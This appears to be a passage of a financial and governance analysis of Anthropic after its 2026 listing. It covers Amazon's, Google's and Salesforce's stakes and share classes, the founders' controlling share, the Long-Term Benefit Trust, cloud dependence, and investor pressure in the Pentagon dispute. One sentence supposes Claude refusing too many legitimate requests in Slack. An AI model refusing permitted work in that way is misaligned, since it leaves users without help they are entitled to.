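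Amazon has converted only part of its notes. Cape Fear Advisors' values for 30 September imply that Amazon then held preferred stock equal to 1.64 billion of today's shares and notes convertible into another 1.84 billion. After the listing it owned 1.94 billion shares, so it had converted notes into about 0.3 billion of them.

Amazon stopped there because it can convert notes only while its stake stays at or below 12% of Anthropic, and it chose not to waive that limit for the listing. It owns 14.6% of the outstanding stock, so the cap must use a different measure, perhaps one that counts shares Anthropic has yet to issue. Amazon loses little by waiting, because the notes gain value as the shares do.

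Amazon also got a good price on its later shares. In April 2026 it agreed to invest another $5 billion, and possibly $20 billion more later. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports a pre-money valuation of $350 billion, the same as in the Series G two months earlier, although other investors were by then offering more than $800 billion. In the same agreement, Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud and to keep using its Trainium chips, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Salesforce had nothing comparable to offer, and it most likely invested at the full $965 billion valuation when it bought again in May.

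### How Google built its stake

Google took part in the Series C and continued to invest. Filings from its US antitrust case put its stake at 14% in early 2025, after investments of more than $3 billion. They also showed that Google could own no more than 15% of Anthropic and had no voting rights, board seat or right to send an observer to board meetings.

In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion more. It paid $10 billion immediately and made the other $30 billion depend on milestones (Nolan, 2026). By November, $20 billion of the commitment remained, so Google had apparently paid another $10 billion. These sums roughly add up to the $23 billion that Lichtenberg gives as Google's investment before the listing.

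Google invested its latest $10 billion in a private share sale held alongside the listing. The purchase counted towards its existing commitment, leaving $10 billion still available to Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), if the purchase had taken Google over its ownership limit, the agreement would have given it fewer shares and a note for the rest. Cape Fear Advisors put that limit at 14.99%. Google has invested about $30 billion since early 2025, but its percentage stake has fallen slightly because Anthropic issued so many shares to others.

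### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic separates ownership from control by issuing several classes of stock. Each Class A share, the kind sold to the public, has one vote. Class N shares have the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares. If either sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares generally become Class A, so the buyer can vote.

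A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. This majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. The Class A shares split the remaining 49.9% of the votes.

The founders still cannot choose the whole board. The general vote decides three of the seven seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four through a separate class of stock. The Trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Anthropic expected the Trust to focus on extreme events rather than everyday commercial decisions, for example by giving the company's leaders reason to check new models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them.

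The Trust's power in a conflict is less clear. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 with a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and concludes from the registration statement that the founders can now overrule it if the employees join them. If he is right, the main threat to the Trust's independence comes from inside the company, since Amazon, Google and Salesforce could not overrule it.

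#### The investors' seat on the board

Investors once had their own board seat. Anthropic created it when the Series C closed, for investors in that round and later ones to fill. Spark Capital's Yasmin Razavi almost certainly held it, since she joined the board with that round. Salesforce may have had a small say in choosing the director if its shares carried votes.

That right appears to have ended with the listing, since the general vote and the Trust now fill all seven seats. Razavi remains on the board, and *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi, tânăra născută în Iran* (Ciobanu, 2026) describes her as the board's only outside investor. But the founders' share now decides the three seats the Trust doesn't fill, so she keeps hers only as long as the founders want her there.

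#### Salesforce's votes

Salesforce has not said which class of shares it holds. Anthropic describes the holders of Class N as mainly "strategic business partners", which could include Salesforce. If Salesforce holds Class A instead, it would have roughly 89 million of at most 9.6 billion votes in that class, or about half a percent of the general vote. That would be more votes than Amazon and Google have combined, but Salesforce could not change the result of any vote in which the founders' share counts.

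### Contracts and computing power

Amazon and Google have influence over Anthropic through their cloud partnerships as well as their shares. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, an antitrust regulator, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers' revenue, rights to be consulted on or to control certain decisions, and some exclusive rights. The developers also had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about them. The staff often described terms without naming the partnership, so readers can't tell from the report exactly what Amazon or Google could demand of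 Anthropic.

Anthropic's listing documents disclose some terms of Google's and Amazon's funding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic has redacted the targets. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors), Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

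Anthropic's dependence on the two companies for computing power and sales probably matters more than any of these clauses. Anthropic must pay for the computing capacity it has ordered even if it doesn't use it. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The cloud companies take a fee on those sales and can see some of Anthropic's prices and terms. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that they may put their own computing needs first.

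However, neither Google nor Amazon is Anthropic's only supplier of computing capacity. In a May 2026 statement published by GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner" but also listed large capacity deals with Google and Broadcom and with SpaceX. Having several suppliers limits what any one of them can demand, although replacing several gigawatts of capacity at short notice would be very hard.

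Salesforce has almost none of this influence. It supplies Anthropic with office and customer-management software, which Anthropic could replace, though with some trouble. It is also a large but not essential customer. Its $300 million for all of 2026 is less than 1% of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of the year, which were about $33 billion.

Neither company has disclosed any right for Salesforce to receive confidential information, veto decisions or get exclusive access to models, though Salesforce may have had some of these rights. Rijo lists an investors' rights agreement among the exhibits. Such agreements commonly give private investors financial information and the chance to buy into later rounds, which would fit Salesforce's repeated purchases. But these rights usually end when a company goes public, and they seldom give a small holder any say in how the company is run.

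### Could investors press Anthropic to relax its safety commitments?

Critics often argue that Anthropic will give up safety commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, because its investors want growth. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, critics call Anthropic's governance weak and open to investors' influence, and suggest that fundraising and competition drive its decisions more than formal safety rules do.

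An investor could get Anthropic to loosen its commitments only if it wanted them loosened, had leverage over the company, and stood to gain more than it lost by using that leverage. The people who run Anthropic would also have to be willing to give in.

#### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google have mixed motives about how quickly Anthropic releases models. Faster releases would bring them more fees, more demand for computing power and more valuable shares. But both also sell competing models, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova, so either might welcome a delay. Both would also suffer if a model they had sold to their customers caused a disaster.

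Google and Amazon clearly have leverage over Anthropic, because it could not run Claude at its present scale without their chips. Using that leverage openly would be expensive. If Google withheld capacity, it would risk a contract worth about $16.5 billion a year and a stake worth $147 billion, and it would probably face a lawsuit. Zinner points out that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

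The more serious possibility is that financial pressure could influence Anthropic without any investor making a threat. Suppose Anthropic finds a dangerous ability in a new model and considers delaying its release for six months. It would lose revenue and might miss the targets for Google's money, but would still have to pay for computing power. For this reason, Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

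Anthropic can afford such a delay for now. About $70.7 billion of its commitments come due in the twelve months after September 2026, roughly four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. But it had $131 billion in hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and raised about $117 billion more after costs. Google's remaining $10 billion is small by comparison. The pressure could become much stronger later, since Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure.

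Whether Anthropic's leaders would give in to investor pressure depends on the founders and the Trust. No investor can vote them out, and the directors of a public benefit corporation may lawfully put safety ahead of profit. These protections help only if the leaders want to resist. The founders could also relax a commitment for commercial reasons without an investor asking them to.

#### Salesforce

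The argument is far weaker for Salesforce. It has some interest in cheaper and more capable models, but its customers include banks and hospitals that want predictable ones. Salesforce Ventures cited customers' control over a model's principles as a reason to invest. Salesforce's share of any extra profit from looser rules would be well under 1%.

Salesforce can best persuade Anthropic through its business as a customer. It puts Claude in front of many office workers through Slack, and Anthropic used it as a case study in its listing documents. If Claude refused too many legitimate requests in Slack, Salesforce could ask Anthropic to change that and credibly threaten to use OpenAI's models more. Anthropic would probably listen, but it would listen just as closely to a customer of the same size that owned no shares, so this influence doesn't come from the stake.

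Salesforce could not pressure Anthropic by selling its shares either, because its whole stake is worth less than a tenth of what investors bought in the public offering.

### What investors have done so far

The closest documented case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could have cut it off from military contractors.

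According to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), Dario Amodei discussed the Pentagon dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq also contacted Anthropic's executives. Investors wanted a settlement, and some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials. But they also told Anthropic that they supported it, and some thought he would lose employees and customers if he appeared to surrender. Fortune (2026) found that some investors were pleased with the goodwill Anthropic had earned.

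An industry group that includes Amazon wrote to Hegseth to express concern about the threatened label. But Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up at a meeting with Hegseth, according to two people briefed on it (Albergotti, 2026, *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*). Other investors kept quiet in public, and one said that Anthropic had asked them to.

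This was pressure to end a conflict, and dropping the two bans was one obvious way to end it. None of these reports describes an investor asking Anthropic to drop the bans, and Anthropic was still refusing to in early March.

In June 2026, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy was among several technology executives who warned senior US officials about security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models, according to a single source cited in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). That same week, the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It is unknown whether Jassy's warning influenced the order, or whether Amazon's position as a competitor influenced the warning. Amazon has no votes in Anthropic, but it did not need them to raise concerns with the government.

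There is no documented case of an investor demanding that Anthropic weaken its safety testing or its rules for releasing models. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a large supplier could ask in private. Salesforce does not appear in the accounts of either episode.
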